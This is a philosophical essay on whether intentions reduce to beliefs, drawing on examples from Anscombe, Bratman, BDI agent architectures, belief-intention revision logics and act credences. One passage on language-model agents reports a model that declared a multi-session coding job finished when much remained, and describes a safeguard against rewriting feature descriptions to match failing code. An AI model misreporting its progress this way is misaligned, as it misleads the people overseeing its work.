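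Archer, in *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, explains why this is hard to describe. The borrower can rationally have both plans, but while he has them it would be irrational to leave either the books or the laptop behind. If he had an ordinary intention to return the books and another to renew them, his intentions would conflict, since he can't do both. If he had a single intention to return *or* renew them, he wouldn't need to pack for both.

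The borrower might instead intend to return the books and have a conditional intention to renew them if he fails. Archer rejects this too, because "if I don't return them, I renew them" is logically equivalent to "I return them or I renew them". Returning the books would satisfy that intention, so nothing would require him to take his laptop. This argument seems hasty. *Uncertainty and Intention* (Lennertz 2023) describes a view on which conditional intentions guide planning for contingencies, and a borrower who plans for the possibility that he forgets to go to the library will want his laptop.

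Holton himself thinks the borrower has two partial intentions. He defines an intention as partial if the person also has an alternative intention designed to achieve the same end. Someone can consistently have a credence of 0.45 in an outcome and 0.55 in its opposite, and Holton thinks partial intentions may conflict in the same way. They still require the person to take the necessary means, so the borrower has to pack both items.

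Archer objects that this definition only describes the situation that partial intentions were meant to explain. He thinks ordinary intentions are enough to explain it: the borrower intends to keep his library privileges, to *try* to return the books and to *try* to renew them. He can try both even though he can't succeed at both. Holton had rejected this idea because the library isn't under siege, and a man who gets home with the books still in his bag hasn't even tried to return them. Archer answers that forgetfulness is as real an obstacle as a siege, and that a person can intend to try something and never get round to trying.

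To defend this without facing the problem of the log, Archer needs a demanding notion of trying. He imagines Emma, who has $500 at an auction and bids for a vase until the price passes $350. He says she stops trying to buy it when she stops doing what she believes necessary. On this notion, trying to do something requires doing everything in one's power that one thinks it takes. The man who won't bend his knees therefore isn't trying to lift the log, so even an intention to try would require him to bend them.

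That is a reasonable defence of ordinary intentions, but it doesn't help the cognitivist. The more trying requires, the more reason the borrower has to doubt that he will try. Archer says that packing the books is already trying to return them. But if packing were enough, the borrower would have carried out his intention before he left the office, and the intention couldn't make him turn off towards the library.

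An agent with only beliefs and goals might do what the borrower does. Suppose the borrower has a 0.3 chance of remembering the library, and a 0.8 chance of finding the password if he goes straight home with his laptop. His risk of suspension is 0.7 if he takes only the books, 0.2 if he takes only the laptop, and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 if he takes both. He should pack both if reducing the risk from 0.2 to 0.14 is worth carrying the books. The case therefore counts more against the claim that intentions are beliefs than against an engineer's hope of doing without intentions.

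### "I'll probably go"

People often announce plans they are unsure about. In Lennertz's example, your flatmate notices on a busy Friday that you are out of eggs, and you say, "I will probably go to the store today." This directly expresses a high credence that you will go. Sometimes it expresses nothing more, as when a habitual sleepwalker about to take a nap says it purely as a forecast.

On an ordinary Friday you also seem to express some sort of intention. If you then lent your car to a neighbour for the whole day, knowing that you couldn't get to the shop without it, your flatmate could reasonably complain. The sleepwalker could lend out her car without being inconsistent in this way.

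Lennertz considers two explanations and doesn't choose between them. You may have an ordinary intention to go but some doubt about whether you will, in which case intending doesn't imply believing. Or you may have a partial intention, which doesn't fully commit you to going, in which case intending doesn't imply commitment. Your flatmate would probably blame you less for not going than if you had simply said "I will go", which favours partial intentions. But partial intentions don't seem to vary in strength as credences do. If you say it is *improbable* that you will go, and then you go, nobody would say you had carried out a weak intention.

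Lennertz credits a reviewer with a more helpful distinction. You may be unsure whether the shop will still be open when you finish work, or you may be open to changing your mind, or both. If your only doubt is about the world, such as whether the shop will be open, your plan is settled, but if you might change your mind, the plan itself isn't quite settled. The word "probably" doesn't show which doubt you have. Your flatmate could find out by asking what might stop you, which would be worth doing because looking up the opening hours can resolve only the first doubt.

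An agent that stored only an act credence of 0.8 would lose the distinction between doubt about the plan and doubt about the shop. A reductionist can restore it with two credences, one that you will stick to the plan and one that the shop will be open if you do. Their product is 0.8 both when you are settled on going but the shop may be closed (1 × 0.8) and when you are wavering but the shop is sure to be open (0.8 × 1). The two credences record the distinction, but the first is about whether you will stay settled on going, so the reductionist still has to say what being settled is.

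### The poisoned water

Anscombe's *Intention* also contains a famous example of foresight without intention. A man's job is to pump drinking water into a house. Someone has poisoned the source, and in one version the man knows this but keeps pumping. He doesn't care about the poison and just wants his pay. He is practically certain that he will poison the household, but he doesn't intend to. That may not make him much less guilty, but it means he has a belief about what he will do without the matching intention.

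Together, the copier and the pumper rule out any simple credence threshold for intention. The copier intends to succeed with a credence of only 0.4 that he will, while the pumper is almost certain that he will poison the household but doesn't intend to. Setiya's condition doesn't separate the two cases either, if we treat it as sufficient for intention, because deciding to pump made the man far more confident that he would poison the household than he would otherwise have been.

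Ratoff has a better answer. On his theory, an intention is a belief that represents itself as leading to the action by way of a plan. In the pumper's view, he will poison the household because he is pumping poisoned water, not because he believes he will poison it, so this belief isn't an intention. The backward inference from ends to causes gives the same result. The pumper can reason from getting paid back to pumping, but not to poisoning the household, which is an effect of the pumping and does nothing to bring about the pay. If the employer paid only when the household fell ill, the poisoning would be a cause of the pay, and the theory would correctly count it as something he intends.

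The direction of planning seems to explain most of the difference between intending and foreseeing here, and self-reference rather little. The pumper believes that he will poison the household, and that he will do so only if he keeps pumping. If he planned to stop, his beliefs would be inconsistent. So his belief about the poison also puts some pressure on him to continue, and if he noticed this, he could correctly believe that it did. He still wouldn't intend the poisoning, because none of his plans starts from it.

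If the poison ran out, a murderer at the same pump would look for more, while the man who wants his pay would go on pumping clean water. Both were nearly certain they would poison the household, and both have received the same news. Ratoff can explain the difference by their evidence. The pumper expected to poison the household only because there was poison in the water, so he drops the belief when the poison is gone. The murderer also has evidence that he is out to kill these people, and running out of poison doesn't weaken that evidence.

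Marušić and Schwenkler, who distinguish intentions from predictions by their grounds, can say something similar. The pumper's belief about the poison is based on evidence about the water, while his belief that he will pump is based on the appeal of being paid.

Both replies are good, but both need more than a list of credences. To predict what the two men will do when the poison runs out, an engineer would also have to record what each belief is based on, or how it fits into a plan.

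### Necessary means and known consequences

Beddor and Goldstein, in *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention*, discuss Carol, who intends to get drunk this evening. She knows that she will have to buy alcohol first and will have a hangover afterwards. If she intends to get drunk, it would be irrational for her not to intend to buy the alcohol. But she needn't intend to have the hangover.

Beliefs don't work like this. If Carol believes she will get drunk, she should also believe she will buy alcohol and have a hangover. If her intentions were her beliefs about the evening, she would have to intend all three.

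Beddor and Goldstein explain the difference by treating an intention as an answer to the question of what to do. They represent this question as a set of mutually exclusive courses of action, which they call a decision problem. Carol's has four:

- buy and drink
- buy and don't drink
- don't buy and drink
- don't buy and don't drink

They also consider every way things could go that fits her intentions, and call these her conative alternatives. She intends something if and only if it happens in all of them and corresponds to one or more of the courses of action in her decision problem. Drinking, for example, corresponds to the first and third.

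The rule about means follows from two further assumptions. First, everything compatible with Carol's intentions is also compatible with her beliefs. Second, if an action is part of her decision problem, so is anything she considers a necessary means to it. Carol drinks in all her conative alternatives. In every possibility compatible with her beliefs where she drinks, she also buys alcohol, so she buys it in all her conative alternatives too. Buying is part of her decision problem because drinking is, so she intends to buy alcohol.

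She also has a hangover in all those alternatives, but it doesn't correspond to any combination of the four courses of action, so she doesn't intend it. The second condition also explains why police officers who intend to arrest whoever committed a murder don't intend there to have been a murder, since whether there was one isn't something they could be deciding.

For this to work, Carol's decision problem has to include some possibilities that she has ruled out, such as getting drunk and waking up fresh. Suppose it included only what she believes possible, and she was sure that she would have a hangover if and only if she got drunk. Getting drunk and having a hangover would then occur in the same possibilities, and the theory would imply that she intended the hangover after all.

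One can also ask why the means belong in the decision problem and the consequences don't. Beddor and Goldstein answer that considering things takes effort. Thinking about whether to buy alcohol makes Carol more likely to get her drink, but thinking about the hangover doesn't help. A more reflective Carol might think about the hangover anyway and decide that the evening is worth it. For her, they suggest leaving out of the decision problem any act that she doesn't believe will help bring about what she wants overall. The hangover is then left out because it is an effect of getting what she wants. For a very similar reason, the poisoning is not part of the pumper's plan.

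Beddor and Goldstein don't take sides between belief and intention. In the version they offer to cognitivists, Carol intends whatever she believes will happen, as long as it corresponds to part of her decision problem. A reductionist can accept this, and it is probably her best way to deal with side effects. But the reductionist would then have to store more than Carol's beliefs. She would also need to store what Carol is deciding and, for the reflective Carol, what Carol wants.

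### When the means are missing

Brunero asks whether the rules for belief alone can explain the rule about means. His example is a traveller who intends to fly to New York this afternoon. She believes she will get there only if she intends to buy a ticket, but she doesn't intend to buy one. She can put this right by forming the intention, giving up the trip or changing her mind about needing a ticket.

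A cognitivist can try to explain what is wrong with her in terms of belief. If she intends to go, she believes that she will go. She also believes that she will go only if she intends to buy a ticket. So she should believe that she intends to buy one.

But the traveller can believe that she intends to buy a ticket without intending to buy it. Bratman argues that the explanation fails here, because people can be mistaken about their own intentions. She may have spent so long comparing fares that she thinks she has settled on one when she hasn't. Her beliefs are then coherent, but she still lacks the intention she needs. Setiya replies that such a false belief would itself be irrational, but Brunero points out that being wrong about one's own mind needn't involve any incoherence.

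Perhaps the traveller's mistake excuses her. We don't call people irrational for failing to intend a means they don't know is necessary, and Brunero thinks the cognitivist's best move may be to treat this mistake the same way. That may settle whether to criticise her, but she still won't have a ticket. Suppose a delivery robot's self-model lists a recharge as scheduled, but its scheduler has no entry for one. The robot's beliefs may be coherent, and even reasonable, but its battery will still run flat. It needs the entry in the scheduler as well as the belief that it is there.

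Brunero's own main objection concerns how an agent can resolve the conflict. He first constructs what he considers the best cognitivist explanation, which assumes only that nobody can intend to do something while believing that she certainly won't do it. The traveller knows that she doesn't intend to buy a ticket, and she believes that if she doesn't intend to buy one, she certainly won't get to New York. Logically, she must either conclude that she certainly won't get there, which would end her intention to go, or give up one of the two beliefs.

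So far, this matches the practical rule. But someone whose beliefs conflict should keep the ones with the best evidence. The traveller can tell by introspection that she doesn't intend to buy a ticket, and she has hardly any evidence to the contrary. If she went by the evidence, she would almost always have to conclude that she isn't going. The practical rule allows her either to give up the trip or to buy the ticket, depending on whether New York is worth the fare.

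A cognitivist can reply that the traveller learns only about the present from introspection. She doesn't intend to buy a ticket yet, but if she usually gets round to buying her tickets, she has good evidence that she soon will. This reply is fair while she has plenty of time, but it becomes weaker as the flight fills up. When one seat is left and she still hasn't decided to buy it, her evidence that she won't go is about as strong as it will ever be, even though she can still buy the seat.

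## A politician's choice in a belief, desire and intention architecture

Since the late 1980s, many designers of software agents have used a belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, which keeps separate records of what the agent believes, what it wants and which plans it has committed to. An engineer could check the record of plans to see whether the traveller to New York had committed to buying her ticket, whatever she believed about herself.

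In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (2013, first presented in 1991), Rao and Georgeff show how an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions reaches a decision. Their example is Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives, who can stand for the House again, stand for the Senate or retire. He would certainly keep his House seat, but he might lose a Senate race. He can commission a poll first, in which a majority will either approve or disapprove of his switching to the Senate. Winning a Senate seat is worth 300 to him, keeping his House seat 200 and losing a Senate race 100.

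### Four trees

Phil doesn't know whether he would win a Senate race or what a poll would find. Rao and Georgeff represent this uncertainty as four possible worlds, each drawn as a tree with a single past and a branching future. The branches within a tree are things Phil could do, such as taking a poll and then standing for the Senate. He can't turn a world where he would lose into one where he would win, but he can rule out some of the worlds by taking a poll.

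The probabilities belong to the trees. Rao and Georgeff give a favourable poll a probability of 0.42. Suppose it is made up like this:

| World | Probability | Value of standing for the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Poll would approve, Phil would win | 0.24 | 300 |
| Poll would approve, Phil would lose | 0.18 | 100 |
| Poll would disapprove, Phil would win | 0.16 | 300 |
| Poll would disapprove, Phil would lose | 0.42 | 100 |

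The branches have no probabilities. Phil is certain that he can stand for the Senate, because that branch is in all four trees, but the model includes no credence that he will. The model therefore represents his options without any act credences, which is impossible on the reductive view.

Phil's goals are a second set of trees, made by cutting branches from his belief trees. He believes he could retire, but he doesn't take the idea seriously, so he cuts that branch and gives it no value. He then deliberates and cuts more branches, and the trees that remain represent his intentions. Rao and Georgeff require every belief tree to contain a goal tree, and every goal tree to contain an intention tree. They also require each intention tree to come from a goal tree, and each goal tree to come from a belief tree. Phil therefore can't intend something he doesn't believe he could do.

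Phil can't keep the best branch of each tree. If the poll is favourable, the Senate is best in the world where he would win and the House is best in the world where he would lose, but he can't tell which world he is in, so he has to prune both trees in the same way. His chance of winning after a favourable poll is 0.24 / 0.42, or about 0.57, so standing for the Senate is worth about 214 on average, more than the 200 he gets from the House. After an unfavourable poll, his chance is about 0.28 and the Senate is worth only 155. If Phil maximises expected value, he will commission the poll, stand for the Senate if it is favourable and stand for the House if it isn't. This plan is worth 206 on average.

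Rao and Georgeff also consider a more cautious rule, maximin, which picks the plan with the best worst outcome. If Phil follows it, he intends to stand for the House whatever happens. His intention is different, although his beliefs and payoffs are the same as before. A reductionist can fairly reply that anyone who knew which rule Phil followed could work out his intention whenever needed. On that view, the third set of trees is only a saved result, worth keeping if it took a long time to calculate.

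### One table instead of four trees

To merge the four trees into a single probability distribution, Phil has to assign probabilities to his own choices. Suppose that before deliberating, and ignoring the poll, he gives 0.5 to running for the Senate, 0.5 to running for the House and 0 to retiring. If he runs for the Senate, his overall chance of winning is 0.4. The merged distribution then has four entries: Senate and win 0.2, Senate and lose 0.3, House 0.5, retire 0.

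Like the delivery robot's figures for the turn and the weather, Phil's figures don't show which outcomes are up to him. They would be just as accurate for a politician whose party tosses a coin to decide which race he enters, but who can choose to lose a Senate race on purpose and will do so with probability 0.6. Phil should deliberate about which race to enter, since the voters decide whether he wins. The other politician has the same table, but he should deliberate about whether to lose if he is entered in the Senate race.

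The table also makes retiring look impossible. Phil gives retiring the same probability as winning a seat in the Norwegian parliament, 0, but he could retire tomorrow. In the trees, retiring stays among his beliefs after he removes it from his goals, so he could put it back in his goals if a doctor gave him bad news. In the table, conditioning on the bad news can't bring retirement back, because conditioning never raises a probability from 0. He could have given retirement a probability of 0.001, but a figure that low might mean either that he doesn't want to retire or that retiring would be hard to arrange.

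As before, a reductionist can repair the table by adding beliefs about what depends on Phil's choice. Rao and Georgeff's belief trees represent such beliefs, so flattening the trees doesn't show that intentions are more than beliefs.

### What a plan is for

The case for a separate store of intentions comes mainly from Michael Bratman's planning theory. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he asked why people form intentions for the future when they could decide each thing as it comes up. One reason is that deliberation takes time, and there is often little of it when the moment to act arrives. The other is that people need to coordinate with each other and with their own later activities.

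Bratman's example is his own plan to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. Because of this plan, he has to work out how to get from his hotel to the airport in a way that fits with his other plans. He has arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules out the afternoon limousine without comparing its merits with those of other options. He weighs speed and convenience against cost only for the remaining options, a cab or a bus after the meeting.

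According to Roy's *Thinking before Acting* (2008), philosophers used to treat intentions as a product of deliberation, and many now also treat them as a starting point for it, alongside preferences and information. Phil's decision can illustrate both roles. Rao and Georgeff suggest that an earlier intention to be rich and famous might have led him to consider the Senate. If he had already settled on the Senate, his decision tree would have no House branch to evaluate.

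None of this would work if people kept reconsidering their plans. Bratman therefore holds that intentions resist reconsideration, sometimes even when the facts change. Suppose he has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, and he discovers at the door that tickets cost more than he expected. He might prefer the concert if he thought it through again, but the improvement might not be worth the trouble. In that case it can be reasonable for him to go to the play, even though he would reasonably have chosen differently if he had started from scratch. Donald Davidson had compared an intention to an interim report, which there is no general reason to follow once it turns out to rest on a mistaken view of the situation. Bratman thinks this comparison overlooks the effort that reconsidering takes.

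People usually don't calculate whether to reconsider an intention, since that would use up the time they were trying to save. They rely on habits, and Bratman considers a habit reasonable if it serves the person's rational desires well enough in the long run. He doesn't think an intention adds a further reason to act of the same basic kind as desires and beliefs provide, which makes his argument easier for a reductionist to accept. If stable intentions are valuable because thinking takes time and effort, an agent that could think instantly and effortlessly would have much less use for them, though it might still need them to coordinate with others.

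Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned these ideas into a design for an artificial agent whose plans limit how much further reasoning it does. A filter discards options that conflict with the agent's current plans, and an override lets some of them through. If Phil had decided to run for the Senate, the filter would discard an invitation to run for mayor, but the override might let him consider an offer to become Secretary of State.

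### Choice with commitment

In *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque took a different approach. They didn't add intention to their logic as a basic state. They defined it from belief, goals, action and time. An agent has a *persistent goal* that something be true if three conditions hold:

1. The agent believes that it isn't true now.
2. It is true at some later time in all the futures the agent has chosen to pursue.
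3. The agent will keep this goal at least until it believes that the thing is true or that it never will be.

To intend an action is then to have a persistent goal of doing it right after believing that one is about to do it. The belief requirement rules out success by accident. A weaker version also lets the agent drop the goal if it no longer believes in its reason for having it.

This definition reduces intention, but not to belief. The second condition relies on a notion of choosing among futures, which no set of forecasts would supply. The third condition constrains how the agent's goals change over time. Phil can't satisfy it just by being in the right state on Monday, because it also depends on what happens to his goal on Tuesday. Something in him must keep the goal in place until then. The definition doesn't specify what that is, and a stored intention would be an obvious candidate.

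Rao and Georgeff, by contrast, treat intention as basic and add rules for how long it lasts. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), they use these rules to distinguish several types of agent. Suppose Phil intends to win a Senate seat and then misses the deadline for entering the race. If he is blindly committed, he will keep his intention until he believes he has won. If he is single-minded, he will also give it up once he no longer believes that winning is possible. If he is open-minded, he will also give it up once he stops wanting the seat. All three types could have had the same beliefs, goals and intentions on the day Phil decided, so they differ in how they revise their intentions.

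The reductive view also appears in computer science. Singh (1994), in a chapter called *Intentions*, discusses James Allen's proposal that an agent intends a future action if it believes it will carry out a plan that includes that action. Singh objects that an agent may believe it will do something without being committed to trying again if the first attempt fails. An agent also has many beliefs about the future, including some about events it intends to prevent, and it isn't clear how such beliefs would lead it to act in a particular way.

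Singh accepts that a careful definition might single out the right beliefs about one's own actions and give them most of the properties of intentions, but he doubts that anything would be gained by it. A designer who has separated these beliefs from all the others may as well call them intentions. This seems right as a point about engineering, and it leaves the two sides with less to disagree about.

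Giving intentions their own trees doesn't solve every problem either. If Phil stands for the Senate after the poll has approved, he has a 57 per cent chance of winning and therefore a 43 per cent chance of losing. These two facts hold in exactly the same worlds. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, discuss a patient who accepts a treatment with a 50 per cent chance of saving his teeth. They argue that he intends to have a 50 per cent chance of saving them but doesn't intend to have a 50 per cent chance of losing them. If they are right, a set of worlds can't fully represent an intention, whether an engineer stores it with the beliefs or separately. Their logic also records the subject matter of the agent's decision.

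### How often to reconsider

Singh also thought that logic alone couldn't determine how long an agent should keep an intention, since this depends on the resources that acting and thinking use. Researchers had already begun to study the question by experiment. In 1990, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced the Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes that appear and disappear. David Kinny and Georgeff used a simpler version in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), in which the agent only had to reach a hole. They compared cautious agents, which reconsidered after every step, agents that reconsidered after every four steps, and bold agents, which completed each plan before reconsidering. They measured an agent's score as a share of the points available.

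The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly and planning took time, because the cautious ones spent too long thinking. But the cautious agents tended to do better when the world changed quickly, because they noticed when a hole had gone or a better one had appeared.

Suppose a hole is eight steps away, and each round of planning takes as long as two steps. A bold agent plans once and arrives after 10 units of time. An agent that plans every four steps takes 12, and a cautious agent that plans before every step takes 24. If the hole has a 2 per cent chance of disappearing in each unit of time, the chances that it is still there when they arrive are 82, 78 and 62 per cent respectively. If the chance of disappearing is 20 per cent, the bold agent will walk all eight steps and find the hole gone about nine times out of ten. If planning took no time, the cautious agent would arrive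 as early as the bold one and could also change course on the way.

Kinny and Georgeff also found that agents did better if they dropped a target as soon as they noticed it had disappeared. This rule concerns what prompts an agent to think more than how often it thinks, and it is close to single-minded commitment.

These experiments support Bratman's claim that sticking to a plan helps when thinking takes a lot of time. They are weaker evidence for a separate state of intention, since all the agents had plans and differed only in when they reconsidered them. Kinny and Georgeff didn't test the strongest alternative a reductionist could build, which would store no plan but would consider how much time planning takes before each round of planning. Such an agent might perform just as well, although it would somehow have to remember where it was going between rounds.

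### Cancelling a trip to Paris

Suppose an agent intends to take a nine o'clock flight to Paris. It believes that the flight is on the timetable and that it will be in Paris at noon. Its employer then asks it to attend a meeting at the office at nine, and it agrees. It should now stop believing that it will be in Paris at noon, but it has no reason to change its mind about the timetable.

van Zee and Doder (2016), in *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective*, offer a logic that gives this result. They build on a proposal by Yoav Shoham, who pictured an agent as a planner with two databases, one for beliefs and one for intentions. Shoham later helped to develop these ideas into a calendar application, which Google bought in 2015. An intention in this framework is much like a calendar entry, since it consists of an action and a time.

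Van Zee and Doder divide beliefs into two kinds. Strong beliefs are about what is possible or inevitable however the agent acts. Weak beliefs are what follows if the agent also assumes that it will do everything it intends:

WB(B, I) = Cl(B ∪ {do(a)ₜ : (a, t) ∈ I})

B is the set of strong beliefs, and I is the set of intentions. do(a)ₜ means that the agent does action a at time t, and Cl adds everything that follows logically. The belief about the timetable is strong, while the belief about being in Paris is weak.

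When the agent accepts the meeting, the new intention takes priority over the old ones, provided the agent could carry it out. It can't be in two places at nine, so it drops the flight. It may not drop any other intention unless it has to. Grant, Kraus and colleagues (2010) had introduced a similar requirement in *Postulates for revising BDI structures*. The agent then works out its weak beliefs again, and no longer weakly believes that it will be in Paris at noon. Its beliefs about the timetable stay the same, because changing an intention can't alter a strong belief.

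If the airline cancels the flight instead, the agent revises its strong beliefs first. It then drops the intention, which it can no longer carry out, and the belief about Paris. Facts about the world can therefore make the agent drop an intention, but an intention can't make it drop a belief about what the world allows. The separate-state view predicts this difference in the rules of revision.

A calendar also has to get the timing right. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot called Bobby with three successive versions of its software. The first version always switches to the latest request, so it never finishes anything. The second puts off every task until the last possible moment, is held up by an open bridge and reaches the grocery shop just after it closes. The third schedules tasks at fixed times but can't move them,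 so when it cleans for three hours from noon, it misses its two o'clock shopping trip and the household has no dinner.

Suppose the agent had also planned to have lunch in Paris at one. It needn't cancel lunch just because it has cancelled the flight. Van Zee and colleagues let an agent intend an action on the assumption that the necessary conditions will somehow be met, as long as it doesn't believe they won't be. The agent could keep its plan for lunch if there were some other way to arrive in time.

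This has an odd consequence, which van Zee and colleagues point out themselves. Bobby intends to buy food now and cleaning equipment later, but it has money for only one of them. The two intentions are still consistent with its beliefs if it could rob a bank in between. If that is the only way to do both, the logic may imply that Bobby will rob a bank, even though it wants to avoid this no matter what. Bobby would then have derived from its intentions a belief that it will do something it never chose to do. If a designer treated every confident belief about the robot's own actions as an intention, Bobby would intend to rob the bank.

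A reductionist can handle much of the Paris case with a single ordinary probability distribution. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.95 that it will take the flight, 0.98 that it will be in Paris at noon if it does, and 0.02 if it doesn't. Its credence that it will be in Paris is then about 0.93, and falls to 0.02 when it learns that it won't be flying.

The timetable is harder to handle. Suppose the remaining 0.05 is made up of a 0.04 chance that the airline cancels and a 0.01 chance that the agent stays behind although the plane leaves. If the agent learns only that it won't be flying, its credence in a cancellation rises from 0.04 to 0.04 / 0.05, or 0.8. But it is staying because of a meeting at its own office, which is no evidence of a problem with the airline. The agent can avoid this mistake by also taking into account the meeting, which completely explains why it isn't flying. So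 one distribution is enough if it includes the causes of the agent's own decisions. With two databases, an engineer gets the right answer without modelling those causes, which would save a great deal of work in a complicated agent.

The logics of van Zee and his colleagues assume that the outcome of every action is certain. Motamed, Alechina and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments*. Their example is Theo, who has exactly $5 and intends to go to a concert that costs $5. If he goes to the ticket office, he has at least a 90 per cent chance of getting in. If he stays at home, there is at most a 1 per cent chance that the venue will send him a free ticket. With a free ticket he could also buy a $5 drink, so a logic that requires only that his plans be possible would let him intend to do both.

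Motamed and colleagues instead require that some course of action achieve all of Theo's intentions with a probability above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.05, he can intend to go to the concert or to buy the drink, but not both. If he intends to go to the concert, he should also believe that he will have spent his money. If the band becomes famous and his chance of getting a ticket at the ticket office falls to 1 per cent, he should give up the concert.

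Motamed and colleagues apply their threshold to the probability of success under the best plan available, and use it to decide which intentions may stay in the store. Audi's and Pears's thresholds apply instead to the agent's confidence that it will act. The man who knowingly pumps poisoned water isn't a problem for Motamed and colleagues' account, because a high probability alone never turns something into an intention.

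### Being settled and still uncertain

Werner (2025), in *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence*, complains that one can learn little from Rao and Georgeff's trees about how intentions relate to plans or to information about the world. He gives each agent an information state, about the facts, and an intentional state, about its strategies. He treats uncertainty about plans as formally as uncertainty about facts, and he defines an entropy for intentional states.

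Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Its usual formula, −Σ p log₂ p, gives an answer in bits. Entropy is 0 when one possibility is certain and 1 for a fair coin toss. The formula applies both to Phil's uncertainty about whether he would win a Senate race and to his uncertainty about which plan to adopt. His probability of winning is 0.4, so the first uncertainty is 0.97 bits. If he were equally drawn to three plans, the second would be 1.58 bits.

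Before the poll, Phil has finished deliberating and settled on one complete plan, to stand for the Senate if the poll approves and for the House if it doesn't. He has no uncertainty left about his plan, but he still doesn't know which race he will enter. His credence in standing for the Senate is 0.42, which gives an entropy of 0.98 bits, almost as much as a fair coin toss. An engineer who measured only Phil's uncertainty about his next action would conclude that he had barely begun to decide.

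A reductionist's best reply is that Phil's intention is a belief about his policy. He is certain that he will stand for the Senate if the poll shows approval and for the House if it doesn't. That works here, but it changes the original claim, because deciding now only has to remove an agent's uncertainty about what it would do in each situation, not about what it will do.

Even then, the same number can describe different states. A rival who has intercepted half of Phil's letters might also be 1.58 bits unsure which of three plans he will follow. She could resolve her uncertainty by reading the rest of the letters, but if Phil is undecided, he can resolve his only by choosing.

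### To-do lists for language models

Agents built on language models have brought back explicit plan stores, usually as ordinary text. These agents often keep a task list that the model can read and edit, in addition to any plans inside the network itself. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that saves its plan to an external memory before it starts work, because the plan might be lost if the text exceeds the model's limit of 200,000 tokens, or fragments of words. The developers of Manus, another agent, reported in the same year that a typical task took about 50 actions. Their agent kept rewriting its to-do list so that its aims stayed near the end of the text, where the model was less likely to lose track of them.

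Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) shows more directly what can go wrong without such a list. Its engineers had a model build a large web application over many sessions, each of which began with no memory of the others. In some of the later sessions, the model saw that much of the code was finished and declared the whole job done. It had good evidence about what existed, but no detailed record of what it still had to build. The engineers then had the first session write out more than 200 required features, all marked as failing. Later sessions worked through the list and were supposed to change only the marks.

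Each entry in that list combines a plan, the description of a feature to be built, with a belief, the mark showing whether the feature works yet. If a test fails, the model should leave the mark at "failing" and repair the code, but it shouldn't rewrite the description to match what the code does. The two parts are on neighbouring lines of the same file, and the rules for changing them keep them separate. In January 2026, Anthropic also replaced the to-do list in Claude Code, its programming tool, with a system that records dependencies between tasks, a simple version of those in the Paris example.

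These lists have less control over behavior than the intentions in a classical BDI agent, where the program carries out whatever plan is in the store. A language model reads its list like any other text, and the list affects the model's actions only through what the model writes next. The model can read "fix the login page" and still start redesigning the logo, because nothing in the file prevents it.

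## A traveller who gives odds on her own choice

Rao and Georgeff's model of Phil did not include act credences. The reductive view needs them because it treats deciding as an act credence rising towards 1, so the agent must already have one while she is deliberating.

Several decision theorists think that a deliberating agent has no credence about which option she will choose. Isaac Levi's slogan for this is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the thesis. On the weak version, an agent who is choosing between options doesn't give any of them a probability of 0 or 1. A reductionist can accept that, since she thinks certainty comes only with the decision. But if the strong version were true, and the agent gave her options no probabilities at all, the reductionist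 would have no account of being undecided.

### The price of a ticket

A traveller is having dinner the evening before a journey. She values the fish at 10 and the soup at 8, in the same units as money. Before she orders, a man at the next table offers to sell her a ticket that pays 5 if she orders the soup.

Decision theorists often measure a person's credence in an event by the price she would pay for a ticket that pays out if the event happens. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) traces the idea to Frank Ramsey, who proposed in 1926 to define degrees of belief by the gambles a person would accept. If the traveller's credence in rain is 0.3, she should pay up to 1.50 for a ticket that pays 5 if it rains. Her betting rate is that price divided by the prize, which is again 0.3.

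The method fails for the soup ticket. If she buys it at a price c and orders the soup, she ends up with 8 + 5 − c = 13 − c. If she refuses it and orders the fish, she gets 10. She should therefore buy the ticket at any price below 3 and then order the soup. That limit is just the prize of 5 minus the 2 points by which she prefers fish. Her betting rate is 3 / 5, or 0.6, even if she had been almost sure she would order the fish.

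This becomes clearer if the man changes the prize:

| Prize if she orders soup | Highest price worth paying | Price divided by prize |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 18 | 0.9 |

For a ticket on the rain, the last column would be the same in every row. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that the appeal of a bet on one's own act depends only on whether the net gain is large enough to make that act the best one. He concluded that people have no betting rates for their own acts, and so no credences about them.

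In Levi's version, the bet is on the dish she prefers, the fish. She should pay up to 5 for a ticket that pays 5 if she orders the fish, because she can order it and get her money back. Her betting rate for fish is therefore 1. Her rate for soup was 0.6, so the two rates add up to 1.6, but credences in outcomes that exclude each other can't add up to more than 1.

Levi instead gives up act credences, because he thinks they would leave the rules of rational choice with nothing to rule out. If the traveller's betting rate for fish is her credence, she is certain that she will order it. Levi also holds that an act isn't an option for an agent who is certain she won't do it, so only the best dishes would be options. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) allows that an agent could coherently have act credences if she doesn't use them to calculate expected values, but he thinks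 they would then be a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

### Credences that are hard to measure

Rabinowicz replies that buying a ticket isn't the same as ordering the soup. The traveller may doubt that she will go through with it once she smells the fish. Let q be her confidence that she would order the soup if she held the ticket, and suppose that without it she would certainly have the fish. Buying at a price c is then worth

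q(13 − c) + (1 − q)(10 − c) = 10 + 3q − c

so she should pay no more than 3q. If q is 1, the limit is 3, as before, but if q is 0.5 it is only 1.50. Her price now depends partly on a credence about her own action. It is still not the credence Spohn was asking about, because it concerns what she would do with the ticket in her hand.

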